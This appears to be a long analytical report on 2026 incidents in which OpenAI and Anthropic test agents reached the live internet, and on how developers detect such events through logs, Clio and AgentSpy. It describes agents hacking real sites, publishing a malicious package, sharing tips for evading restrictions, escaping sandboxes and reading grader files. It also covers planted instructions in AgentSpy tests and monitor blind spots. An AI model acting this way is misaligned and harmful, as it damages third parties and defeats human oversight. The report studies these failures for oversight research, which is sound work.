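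The edit history also leaves out agents that only read. The wiki's operator later published a log of page requests covering four months, which contains 7,254 names. Of these, 2,578 never saved an edit or opened the form for one. De Marzo and colleagues, who worked from the edits, wrote that the wiki had no search that the agents used, but the log contains about 1.58 million searches. Some of these may have come from human visitors or search engines, so they don't prove De Marzo and colleagues wrong. Still, they show how easily people can misjudge what happened on a site from its edit history, even on DseWiki, the best documented site in the affair.

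### What OpenAI said

Before the researchers published, OpenAI said it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen, and that both Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which retells Reuters' first article, the company also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so did not belong in a report about the breach. OpenAI disputed that the activity was hacking, but later confirmed that the agents were its own.

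It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Reuters' unnamed sources said that company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four sources said that some OpenAI investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Willison rightly calls this denial quite narrow. It doesn't address when officials knew or whether anyone other than the lawyers resisted a wider inquiry.

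If the sources are right, OpenAI may have found the wiki activity before the researchers did, and outsiders were only the first to make it public. Whatever OpenAI knew did not help the people affected. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that the company had not contacted him. OpenAI did answer the European Union about the wiki, and Fortune (2026) reports that a New York legislator asked whether the company had meanwhile stonewalled Congress.

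### More websites

The published edits gave other people something to search for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. He had told his own AI agent to look for the odd names and repeated phrases from the wiki.

On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, on the findings of six investigators or groups. Many had found identical text on DseWiki and other sites, posted at around the same time. Others had matched usernames or looked for messages about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites, and Sydney Von Arx, one of the four original researchers, counted 23. Everyone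 who spoke to Reuters agreed that there were more than ten, but Reuters could not verify each claim. Axios adds that most of the finds were small and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to any company.

Outsiders were able to see some of the traces only by luck. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes agents that requested a single news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. These requests left the agents' database queries, and somebody's access key, in the university's traffic log. Kenneth DeGraff, an outside developer, could read them because Vanderbilt publishes its traffic statistics. If the university had kept those statistics private, only its own staff could have found the requests.

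OpenAI told Reuters that its review had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That may well be true, but the statement doesn't cover any milder activity the review had found. By September 10, the company had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### The attempts on Library and Archives Canada

The Canadian case that Transluce reported is of a more serious kind. On May 28 and June 9, 2026, Library and Archives Canada received 899 search queries about divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that 13 of the queries contained "attack payloads", text meant to expose a flaw in the search page. The attempts failed, and Canada's cyber security centre found no sign that anyone had compromised government systems.

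These requests were discovered because Portugal's national web archive had captured them. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* doesn't explain how the archive captured them. Perhaps the agents were using the archive to fetch pages. If so, the Canadian site's logs would show visits from an archive, which would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

Transluce told the Canadian government about the attempts on September 28, 123 days after the first ones, and published two days later. It did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. OpenAI had just apologized for an agent's breach of an Australian government website, but it said only that it was reviewing the reports about Canada and had given officials an initial briefing.

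### What made the agents visible

The agents on DseWiki were easy to study because they wrote in public, on software that kept a dated copy of every edit, and because about half of their usernames referred to OpenAI. They also copied one another. De Marzo and colleagues found that newcomers built their usernames mostly from pieces of recent ones, and that only 6 percent of the pieces were new. This copying gave the group a recognizable style, which is why searching for names and phrases worked so well.

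Agents could do much the same thing without leaving any public trace. They could exchange messages through a private account or a service that deletes text after an hour. They could also use ordinary names and write notes that look like ordinary comments. This would take little more skill than the agents already showed. Although they discussed hiding their traffic and avoiding detection, many of them included the developer's name in their own names, so the episode is a poor guide to what a careful agent would leave behind.

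### Who sent the request?

A site owner who wants to know who made a strange edit can check the site's logs, which typically record the time, page, text, username and network address. The username proves little, because visitors choose their own. On DseWiki, much of the traffic came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other customers. A site owner can't learn much more than this alone. The researchers also found that OpenAI employees had visited the wiki after the activity, which suggests that the company took an interest but doesn't prove that it ran the agents.

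The site owner can see that a page changed but not who was behind it. The developer can know which model was running, in which test, with what instructions, and what the agent wrote in its chain of thought. It may also have a record of every web request the agent sent, but it may not realize that a request changed anything, because on old wiki software the request that saves an edit can look like a request to read a page. Willison thinks OpenAI's restrictions wrongly assumed that requests of this kind could not change anything.

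To connect the two, the site owner has to give the developer the exact time and request, and the developer has to search its records for a match. A match would identify the run, and the run's transcript would show what the agent was trying to do. But the site owner may have deleted the logs or may not want to share data about other visitors, and the developer may prefer not to look. Until the developer checks its records, an outsider can have strong circumstantial evidence and still be wrong. The names and phrases became public on September 4, so anyone could have planted imitations since then. Edits that a site's own server dated to May or June are much harder to fake, so the dates are better evidence than the names.

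It is also hard to judge whether the agents knowingly misbehaved without information from the developer. Lütje found 537 edits in which agents wrote about their own termination, but none in which they discussed whether their actions were allowed. The agents' tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions suggest that they knew of some limits. Their instructions and chains of thought would probably settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

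### Does this mean there are many more?

Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." Yoon thought there was almost certainly more. He is probably right, because volunteers who found new sites within hours are unlikely to have found them all. The number of remaining sites could be small or in the thousands.

The overlap between two independent searches can sometimes give an estimate of the total number of sites. Ecologists count fish this way. If one search finds *a* sites, another finds *b*, and *m* sites are on both lists, the total is roughly *ab/m*. Yoon found 18 sites and Von Arx found 23, so an overlap of 15 would give a total of about 28, and an overlap of 5 would give about 83. These overlaps are hypothetical because Satter and Seetharaman report only that most investigators found a common core of sites.

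Even knowing the real overlap wouldn't help much, because the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find. Many of the searches started from the same wiki data, so they would tend to find the same sites, which makes the estimate too low. A site that keeps no public text has almost no chance of being on either list.

The searches also looked for agents related to one known group, so all 23 sites may stem from a single failure in one evaluation. The finds can't show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other companies' agents, because OpenAI's agents often named their developer and the others may have done so less often.

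The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI's detection was incomplete. Its agents wrote to a public website for weeks, in a test that it controlled and whose transcripts it could read, and nothing public shows that anyone at the company noticed before the edits stopped on June 22. Somebody may have noticed and said nothing, in which case the failure was in escalation or disclosure, and the behavior was just as unlikely to be reported. Estimating how often such incidents happen requires searching a known number of runs, and only the developers have that information.

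## Anthropic's search of 141,006 test transcripts

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's staff began checking whether its Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The runs that went wrong lacked the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products.

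Anthropic has said little about the method. It had 141,006 transcripts to search and wanted to disclose quickly, so it used what it calls an agentic search, in which AI agents decide which files to open and what to try next. This is fast, but unlike a program that opens every file in turn, it can skip files without anyone noticing.

### Six runs, three organizations

On the first day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, made up of six runs. All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

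In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One of the fifteen leaked credentials that Claude used to enter a security company's database. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

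Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27. The two it could reach at first had not detected anything, although the database of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked contained user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. PyPI did detect the package, but Anthropic's account doesn't indicate that anyone traced it to an AI test. As Willison noted, the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found it only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a recheck of the logs.

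Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a misbehavior rate, because many of the runs may never have had an open connection through which an agent could attack a company. A better denominator would be the number of runs in the misconfigured environments, which Anthropic does not seem to have published.

### The incident the search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, staff found a set that the search had missed. These runs had also had internet access, and they included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, about eight months after it happened, in an assessment of all four incidents.

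The agent had accidentally given its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It recognized this and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it found a way onto the internet, broke into another organization's machine and used a password from a file there to gain administrator access. It then changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent used up its token budget.

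An agent trying to quit eight times is a very clear warning sign. The runs in the four incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had time to intervene. Instead, the January transcript stayed in storage for about seven months.

The first search therefore found three of the four incidents now known, a recall of 75 percent, and six of the seven runs involved. It missed the fourth incident because it never read the January transcript. As far as anyone knows, it found every serious incident in the transcripts it did cover. Anthropic found the gap because it was preparing evidence for METR, so the outside investigation improved the search before METR had published anything about it.

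Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents (agents that work for other agents). An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

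### How far to trust three out of four

Four incidents are too few to estimate the first search's recall precisely. Even if they were a random sample of all the serious incidents in Anthropic's logs, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 19 to 99 percent. They aren't a random sample, because they include only incidents Anthropic found, so the true recall may be lower.

The agents in these incidents also did not try to conceal what they had done, so the result is not evidence about covert action. Both searches relied on AI to judge what agents had written, but AI monitoring may miss such incidents. When Anthropic tested one of its own AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor would probably have missed the incident because it accepted the agent's claim to be in a simulation.

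The wider search's reassuring result also depends on what Anthropic considers severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company rates as much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one case, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. The agent did this only to finish a calculation, but the university might consider the case more serious than Anthropic does.

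Claude Haiku 4.5's false homicide tip, sent on July 18, is another of these cases. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, almost three weeks after publishing the results of the wider search. The search may not have covered that run, or the tip may have looked too minor to report. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The four incidents also exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 from its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it then took a series of unauthorized actions.

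### Estimating what two searches missed

The overlap formula, which was of little use for counting wikis, suits a developer better, because a developer can run two searches over the same transcripts. Let N be the true number of cases, n₁ and n₂ the numbers that the two searches find, and m the number that both find. The second search found m of the n₁ cases that the first had found, so its recall is roughly m/n₁. If it also found that share of all cases, then n₂ = N × m/n₁, which gives

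N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

As an invented example, suppose one search finds 40 cases, another finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 25 = 80. Together the searches found 65 different cases, so both missed about 15, and the first search had a recall of 50 percent.

The formula again needs independent searches, meaning that the second is just as likely to find a case the first missed as one it found. Searches of transcripts are rarely independent, because a conspicuous case is easy for both to find. Suppose the logs also contain 120 cases that the agents disguised so well that neither search could find them. The searches would still find 40 and 50 cases, with 25 in common, and the estimate would still be 80, although the true number would be 200. The estimate will be too high if one search focuses on stolen passwords and the other on false reports, because they will find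 few of the same cases.

The formula estimates that no incidents are missing whenever one search finds everything the other found, even if both searches are poor. This applies to Anthropic's figures, where n₁ = 3, n₂ = 4 and m = 3, so N = 4. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before it ran the wider search. Finding them again was a sensible check that the search worked on known cases, but it can't be used to estimate how many unknown ones remain.

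Applying the formula properly would require Anthropic to run two searches over the same transcripts, with the same definition of a case, and publish how many confirmed cases each found and how many appeared in both. Readers would also need to know whether the searches used the same model and instructions, and whether the people who designed one had seen the results of the other. The less severe cases would be the most useful to count because there are more of them. It would also help to know how many of the 9.2 million transcripts Claude flagged as worrying, and how many of those a person read.

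Staff could also read a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan did not flag, which would avoid the independence problem. But if they read 3,000 and found no cases, even assuming they would recognize every one, the rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent by the rule of three, or about 472,000 transcripts. Random reading therefore works well for finding common problems but not rare ones.

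### A faulty test or a faulty model?

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The exercise required its models to break into systems to capture a flag. They had been told, falsely, that they had no internet access, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic added that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what the agents did.

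The misconfiguration is a fair defense of the models but a weaker one of the company, because it explains how the agents got out but not why nobody noticed. The agent in the January incident left by the same route the research model later used, yet neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs live or reading transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

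In September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its defense of the models. Its researchers had shown the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly stated this in its reasoning for only about 1 percent. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged the possibility more often but behaved much as before, and it abandoned the upload only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and also finds the models reckless.

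Whether Mythos 5 knowingly misbehaved is unclear. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 better, which knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site about 69 percent of the time. That fell to 23 percent when a notice on the system denied permission, and to zero when the operator explicitly forbade it.

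The research model kept attacking in most replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic had cited that decision in July as grounds for cautious optimism.

Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its staff found the right transcripts within two days but described them too mildly because they took the agents' explanations at face value.

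### Tens of thousands of episodes

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on September 26, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources said models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites or trying to get around monitors. The sources expected the total to grow.

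The larger number doesn't contradict Anthropic's count of four, because it includes much milder events. It covers both companies and mixes tests in which staff tried to make a model misbehave, attempts that failed, and real events on other people's systems. A large number of provoked cases may simply mean that the testers are thorough. The failed attempts harmed nobody, though they reveal something about the model's behavior. Mills reports that most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

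In one of her examples, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs. Anthropic had designed the tasks so that the model could solve them only by escaping. According to a Russian-language article, *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), Anthropic rated every case as low in severity because the model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

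Even a low incident rate produces many incidents when there are enough runs. Mills's sources say that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At a rate of 1.5 percent, 500,000 runs would yield 7,500 incidents, and 2 million would yield 30,000.

The number of incidents depends just as much on how an incident is defined. Late in Mythos 5's training, Anthropic's classifier found mild biased reasoning in about 2 percent of episodes, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because its surroundings were simulated. In a hypothetical 10 million episodes, the looser definition would give 200,000 incidents and the stricter one 2,500.

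"Tens of thousands" could therefore mean very different rates. Thirty thousand incidents in 300,000 runs would be one in ten, while the same number in 481 million transcripts would be about one in 16,000. Mills's report is good evidence that the companies have flagged far more incidents than the public has seen, but it can't show how often agents misbehave.

It shows even less about agents working for customers. Her sources say that some incidents happened "in the real world", but this phrase could mean either that an agent was working for a customer or that a test agent reached a live website, as Haiku 4.5 did in Philadelphia.

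## Privacy and the reading of customers' logs

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them and needed no customer's permission to read them. Much of agents' work for customers is harder to search, because the developer may have deleted the transcripts after 30 days, never stored them, or promised that its staff wouldn't look at them. These limits protect medical records, legal files and unreleased code. They also make it less likely that anyone records misaligned behavior or reads the record, which are the first two of the five steps before the public learns of it.

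### Who holds which records

A typical coding agent's harness runs on the user's computer or a company server, while the model usually runs in a data center that belongs to the model's developer or a cloud company. At each step, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model responds with text or a tool call, such as a command to run a script. The harness runs the script and sends back the output. The developer therefore receives the command and whatever the script printed, but no list of the files the script opened or the websites it contacted. Only the user's machine or the company's network could have recorded those.

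Many companies buy access to AI models through a cloud reseller, which may hold the transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Amazon and Google each hold the data retained from their own cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that Google still requires users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Outside services that an agent connects to keep data under their own policies. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank that is willing to pay for logging every step its agents take but would still find the data spread across companies that don't share it.

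Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may run entirely on the customer's own hardware. The developer then receives no logs and will hear of misbehavior only if the user or a victim reports it.

### Thirty days or nothing

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use (the API is the interface through which other software calls a model) for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can get zero data retention, which means that OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but nobody at OpenAI can reread it later.

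These contracts have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and some of its interfaces, including one named "agents", are not eligible for zero retention and may store data until the customer deletes it. Google keeps sessions of its Deep Research agent for seven days, and customers can't switch this off, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Google also tells customers who want zero retention not to enable a feature that saves requests and responses in a database for the customer. A company that follows this advice won't have that record either, although its agent's harness may still keep a log.

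In June 2026, Anthropic instead began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models as the Mythos and Fable families. The company argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works.

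After customers objected, Anthropic announced a system in September that lets them store the logs themselves. Willing (2026) describes the company as backing away from its rule, which is more accurate than the article's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, because thirty-day retention is still the default for these models. The zero retention that eligible customers now get on the Fable models is temporary.

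| Arrangement | Who stores the content | How long | Can the seller's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Yes, to enforce its policies |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nobody at OpenAI | Not at all | No, except suspected child abuse images |
| Anthropic's covered models, default | Anthropic or the reseller | 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
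| Google's ordinary models | Google, if a classifier finds a prompt suspicious | Up to 90 days | Yes |
| The Claude and GPT models that Google classes as "Advanced AI" | Google | Up to 30 days | Yes, if a prompt is flagged |

By default, Google exempts customers who have a Master Agreement from prompt logging for its ordinary models. These are probably its larger customers, so some of the agents with access to the most important systems may also be the least observed.

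Several of the discoveries described earlier took much longer than thirty days. Anthropic found Haiku 4.5's false police tip after 72 days and its January incident after about seven months. If these had been customers' runs under a 30-day rule, the developer would have deleted the transcripts by then, unless a classifier had flagged them in time. A site owner who complained after three months would learn nothing from the developer, even if it wanted to help.

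### Purpose limitation and minimization

Data-protection law would restrict the reading of logs even without these contracts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation), and they may hold only what those purposes require (data minimization). When a business runs an agent on its clients' data, the business normally decides the purposes, and the developer processes the data on its behalf.

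OpenAI (2024) accepted that role in a data-processing contract whose permitted purposes include monitoring for abuse and for "trust and safety". Safety monitoring can therefore be lawful, but the developer has to say in advance what the data is for. It would be hard to justify keeping every transcript for years in case someone thinks of a new kind of misbehavior to look for.

Providers usually say they read customers' logs to catch customers who misuse a model. Google logs suspicious prompts to its ordinary models "solely for the purpose of examining whether a violation" of its usage policies has occurred. Suppose a customer asks for a harmless repair, and the agent carries it out with a password nobody gave it. The customer has broken no policy, and a classifier built to catch people asking for malware is unlikely to flag the run.

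The newer systems are meant to cover a wider range of behavior. OpenAI mentions agents that continue after being told to stop, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions "autonomous misbehavior". But Anthropic's example signals are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen or leaked credentials, none of which would match an agent that falsified a test result.

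### How Clio summarizes conversations

A developer can also study customers' conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. The prompt, which *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces, limits the answer to two sentences and forbids personal identifiers and all proper nouns.

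Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar summaries lie close together. The k-means algorithm sorts the summaries into k groups. It starts with k points as centers, assigns every summary to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of ways to extract private information from such systems, gives the example of a 50-conversation minimum. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of conversations and describes what they have in common. Another model grades the descriptions for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that still contain private information. Analysts see only the descriptions that are left, arranged from broad topics to narrow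 ones.

The minimum size protects people whom a description could identify without naming them. If three employees of a small company ask about selling it, even a vague summary may identify them, but a summary of 5,000 similar conversations reveals little about any one person.

Clio describes common uses well. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered the categories with 94 percent accuracy, against 5 percent for random guessing. It's also cheap, at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the final descriptions contained no private data. But Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because formal methods are difficult to apply to descriptions in ordinary language.

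### Why a rare event disappears

In the earlier example, an agent made a repair with somebody else's password. If an analyst asks what the user wanted, the summary will describe a request to repair a program, and the password will be lost at the first stage. If the analyst instead asks whether the agent did anything the user hadn't allowed, the summary might mention the password, but there would still need to be enough similar summaries to form a group. With a minimum group size of 50 and a sample of one million conversations, a behavior that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 20,000 can't form a visible group of its own.

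K-means also assigns every summary to a group, so a lone case usually ends up among ordinary ones. If the group contains 2,000 conversations and the model that describes it reads 50, the chance that it reads the lone case is 2.5 percent. Even then, the model is supposed to describe what the conversations have in common.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". It also can't prove that a behavior is absent.

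For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the privacy audit, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic used Clio this way to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken a rule. It also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. Removing the minimum sizes makes small groups visible, but a single case can still go unnoticed in a large group. These runs, too, exclude customers with zero retention.

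### Studies of agents in customers' hands

Anthropic has since applied this kind of analysis to millions of interactions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and on its public API. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how much autonomy people give agents, which fields agents work in and whether their actions are risky. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of agents' tool calls on the API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

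*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an unofficial summary, reports that the longest Claude Code sessions, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. It also reports that roughly 20 percent of sessions ran with automatic approval of every action, and that this share rose as users gained experience. In a later study, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026.

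These studies provide rare evidence about customers' own agents, and they suggest that people are supervising these agents less closely. They don't estimate how often agents misbehave, since a user may have ordered a risky action and a forbidden action may look trivial. The later study covers interactive sessions, so it presumably leaves out agents that run unattended, whose misbehavior is the least likely to be noticed.

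### AgentSpy: recording the machine instead of the agent

All of these methods rely on the transcript, which omits what happens inside the programs that an agent starts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records agents from outside, using a tool that runs an agent in a small virtual machine and logs network traffic and system calls. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. An agent's scripts must make these requests too, so the log also covers what they do.

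In one example, an agent runs a script that uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then does the job the user expected. The transcript shows a single command that finished without an error, but the system log shows a program opening a key file and connecting to the server. A log like this would probably also have exposed the false tool records in OpenAI's July incident, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

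The researchers tested three models on 77 tasks, three times each, in the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of these (18 percent), the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run. Much of this was fairly harmless, such as using a search engine that the task hadn't mentioned or looking through nearby folders. But in six cases the agent read the files used to grade its work, and in two it ran the official solution instead of working out the answer. All of these more worrying cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

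In a separate test, AgentSpy used fixed rules, such as an alert whenever a program reads a private key or contacts a server that isn't on an approved list. The researchers planted a malicious instruction in the guidance files for five tasks. The agent followed it in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those, a recall of 78 percent. All four misses were the same attack, a backdoor that added an outside address to a project's settings so that code might later go there. The rules never caught this attack because the change stayed inside the agent's permitted folder and broke none of them, but they caught the other four kinds every time.

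AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without an attack. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 percent, which would be far too high for a company with thousands of runs a day. The tool did not measurably slow the agents, but ten runs per condition were enough to detect only a large slowdown.

These tests used one harness in an isolated environment and did not record customers' machines. The attacks came from planted instructions, not from agents acting against their users on their own initiative, and none targeted the recorder. System calls also don't reveal what an agent knew, so the log can prove that the agent opened a key file but not that it knowingly broke a limit.

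### The case against reading more

Reading more customers' logs is surveillance, even when the purpose is safety. One transcript can contain a patient's file, a company's source code and the passwords that the agent used. A store of millions of transcripts is an obvious target for thieves, and agents can get into such stores too, as OpenAI's did in July. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March. Logs can't leak if developers don't keep them. A strict rule requiring developers to keep logs may also push some customers to run models on their own hardware, where no developer sees the logs.

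Automated flags can also expose innocent people's private information. When Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers, it found that they often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details. If a flag lets a person read the conversation, such a mistake exposes those details to the reviewer.

But checking each request and then deleting it will miss some misbehavior, however good the classifier is. An agent may get around a restriction over forty steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both now acknowledge that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions. I find no answer to this problem in the privacy argument, though this problem is a stronger reason to keep logs for a while than to let the developer's staff read them.

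Reading every log is also impractical. Srikumar and Nguyen note that storing and processing every step is expensive, and that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day. Network engineers dealt with a similar problem by sampling, for example by logging one data packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate has a 99.9 percent chance of missing any single event, so Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring where the stakes are high. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also considers whether an action can be undone and how freely the agent can choose its tools. Concentrating monitoring in this way also supports data minimization, since an agent that summarizes meeting notes needs much less logging than one that transfers money.

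### Flags, customers and metadata

Under Anthropic's default policy for covered models, staff normally can't read conversations, but an approved reviewer can read one that an automated system has flagged. Each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. This protects most customers well, but reviewers can't find misaligned behavior that the automated system misses. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, which also removes the evidence of what the system missed.

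Another approach is to send the alerts to the customer. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to do this with Anthropic's policy, but two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar plan. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated systems to look for patterns across related interactions in storage that the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends alerts directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. The customer then has to assign its own staff to the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

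Customers are in some ways better judges of an agent's behavior, because they know what they allowed it to do. But they have little reason to publicize an embarrassing failure, and each sees only its own cases. If one flaw in a model affects 200 companies, each may dismiss it as an oddity. OpenAI could at least count the alerts in each category and publish the totals without revealing any content. It's less clear what Anthropic would learn from its customers' flags.

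OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. Under one alternative, it keeps encrypted content, including flagged material and a sample of requests, and people may read this content only if the law requires it. The sample could help OpenAI estimate how much its flags miss, although only automated systems could normally check it.

A developer could also delete the content on schedule but keep metadata for longer, such as the time of each tool call, the name of the tool and the web address it contacted. With a year of these records, the developer could tell Library and Archives Canada whether one of its own agents had sent a particular request on May 28. The metadata would not include the agent's instructions, so it could show that the agent sent the request but not whether doing so was misaligned. Keeping metadata also carries a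 privacy risk, because a list of addresses can reveal an illness or a planned merger, and the address of a search page often contains the search terms.

Long-lived metadata would be most useful when the customer keeps the transcripts. The developer could use the metadata to find the run behind a complaint and ask the customer to check the transcript, so the developer would not have to read it. This would work only if the customer had kept the transcript and was willing to report its contents.

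## Experiments on whether monitors catch hidden misbehavior

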